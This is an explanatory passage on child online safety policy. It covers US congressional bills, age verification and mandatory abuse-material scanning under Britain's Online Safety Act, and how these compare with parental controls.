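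A House committee approved Sammy's Law in March 2026, and in late July its Senate sponsors were still pressing Congress to pass it. Meanwhile, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House had passed a broader package of child-safety bills by 267 votes to 117. The package would require age checks on pornographic websites and safeguards for minors who use chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that leading senators want platforms to have a stronger legal duty to prevent harm, which critics say would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Hagen (2026) reported in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* that campaigners were still waiting at the start of October for Congress to pass the Senate's version.

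### Age checks and mandatory scanning in Britain

Britain relies less on parents. Under its Online Safety Act 2023, services that show pornography must make sure under-18s can't normally encounter it. Lueks and colleagues explain that ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. Acceptable methods include checking identity documents or credit cards and using software to estimate age from a face. Social networks and search engines that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to them and take proportionate steps to protect them.

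The main advantage of age checks over household filters is that they protect children whose parents do nothing. But they require adults to prove their age and trust someone with the evidence. They also can't distinguish a mature seventeen-year-old from an anxious one, and parents can't adjust them for their own child. Lueks and colleagues consider both age verification and parental controls effective, if parents switch the controls on, but they rate the side effects of age verification as high and those of parental controls as low. Controls on a phone can also stop a child from installing a VPN, an app that helps users avoid age checks by making the phone appear to be in another country.

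The British Act goes further by allowing Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to scan for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. In 2023 a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could use this power only where scanning was technically feasible, which matters most for encrypted services. Unlike an age check, scanning examines what people send. It also covers people who never asked for it, whereas a family chooses its own filter. Even a small error rate can therefore affect many people. If people sent 100 million private photos a day, software that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag 10,000 innocent photos daily, including some parents' pictures of their own children in the bath.

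The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child doesn't rule out scanning encrypted services for abuse material, but wants strict limits on it. Letting parents decide what to screen is usually gentler than scanning, because a family can change its mind and a mistake affects fewer people. But it doesn't protect a child whose parent produces the abuse material, and scanning may be one of the few ways to find that child.
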